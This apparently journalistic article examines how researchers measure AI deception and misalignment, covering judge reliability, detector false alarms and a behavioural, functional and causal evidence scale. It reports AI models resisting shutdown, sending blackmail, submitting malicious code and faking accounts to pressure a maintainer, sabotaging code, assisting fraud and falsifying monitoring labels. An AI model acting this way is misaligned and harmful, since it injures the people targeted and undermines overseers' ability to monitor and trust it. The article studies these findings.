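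Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that they are measuring the right thing. According to the paper that introduced one test of deception, people agreed with the test's verdicts 97.1 per cent of the time. But Gupta and colleagues found that 18 per cent of its scenarios left out facts that a judge would need to tell whether the model had deceived anyone. They also used honest text with some features of lying, such as an actor reciting a dishonest line, to test detectors that look for deception in a model's internal activity. In several of these trials, the detectors raised a false alarm at least 87 per cent of the time.

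Gupta and colleagues don't want researchers to give up words like "deception". They want the evidence to match the claim, and distinguish three levels.

| Level of evidence | What it establishes | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A model did something at a certain rate, in a certain setting, according to a certain judge | Monitoring, disclosure and further experiments |
| Functional | The behaviour has harmful effects in a realistic setting | Decisions about releasing or regulating a model |
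| Causal | A particular instruction, kind of training or internal mechanism produces the behaviour | Claims about intentions and other causes |

A study doesn't have to go through the levels in order. The original shutdown trials were good behavioural evidence that models sometimes resist being stopped. Calling this behaviour self-preservation makes a claim about its cause, and when Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the likely causes, they found a cause other than self-preservation. The work on the "toxic persona" pattern provides causal evidence, but only about GPT-4o after particular kinds of training.

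The researcher who developed the judge for the original study of emergent misalignment thought the criticism was partly misplaced. He had read perhaps 500 of the answers that the judge marked as misaligned, though not systematically. The team had also added a second judge to screen out incoherent answers, tried different thresholds, and stated that their choice of threshold was arbitrary. He wrote that more judges and human markers would have made the figures more reliable, but would have delayed the paper and added almost nothing to it. He feared that such demands lead to "performative" science, in which authors fill an appendix with checks to satisfy reviewers.

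His defence works for a first study that mainly shows an unexpected effect exists, but not for later work that compares rates. He agreed that a claim such as "this treatment reduces misalignment by 10 per cent" needs a better judge. Another researcher described projects where people wasted days looking for errors in their code because slightly different instructions to the judge had shifted the results by around ten percentage points. The original team had not expected so many others to reuse their questions and scoring.

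### What each mistake costs

People who wrongly attribute a human motive to a model are likely to choose the wrong remedy. A company that believed its model feared death might promise never to delete it, when telling it in one sentence which instruction comes first would do more good. False alarms also make it harder to get attention for real problems.

Expecting an AI model to be as consistent as a person can be just as serious a mistake. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm had resulted. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked just as often after learning that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful. Anyone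 who relied on that answer, as they might rely on a colleague's, would have expected the model not to attack.

The opposite mistake is to stop worrying because a motive isn't human. A model that sends a blackmail message has still sent it, even if it was continuing a dramatic story. In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues could fairly object that the evidence came from contrived scenarios and showed little about how models behave in the real world. But Lindsey now lists attacks on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, among his team's reasons for changing its research. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AIs.

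If a bank's AI assistant helps a customer commit fraud, the bank loses the same amount of money whether the assistant was malicious, confused or playing a role. The cause matters when the bank decides how to respond, because it can rewrite unclear instructions in an afternoon but probably can't retrain the model.
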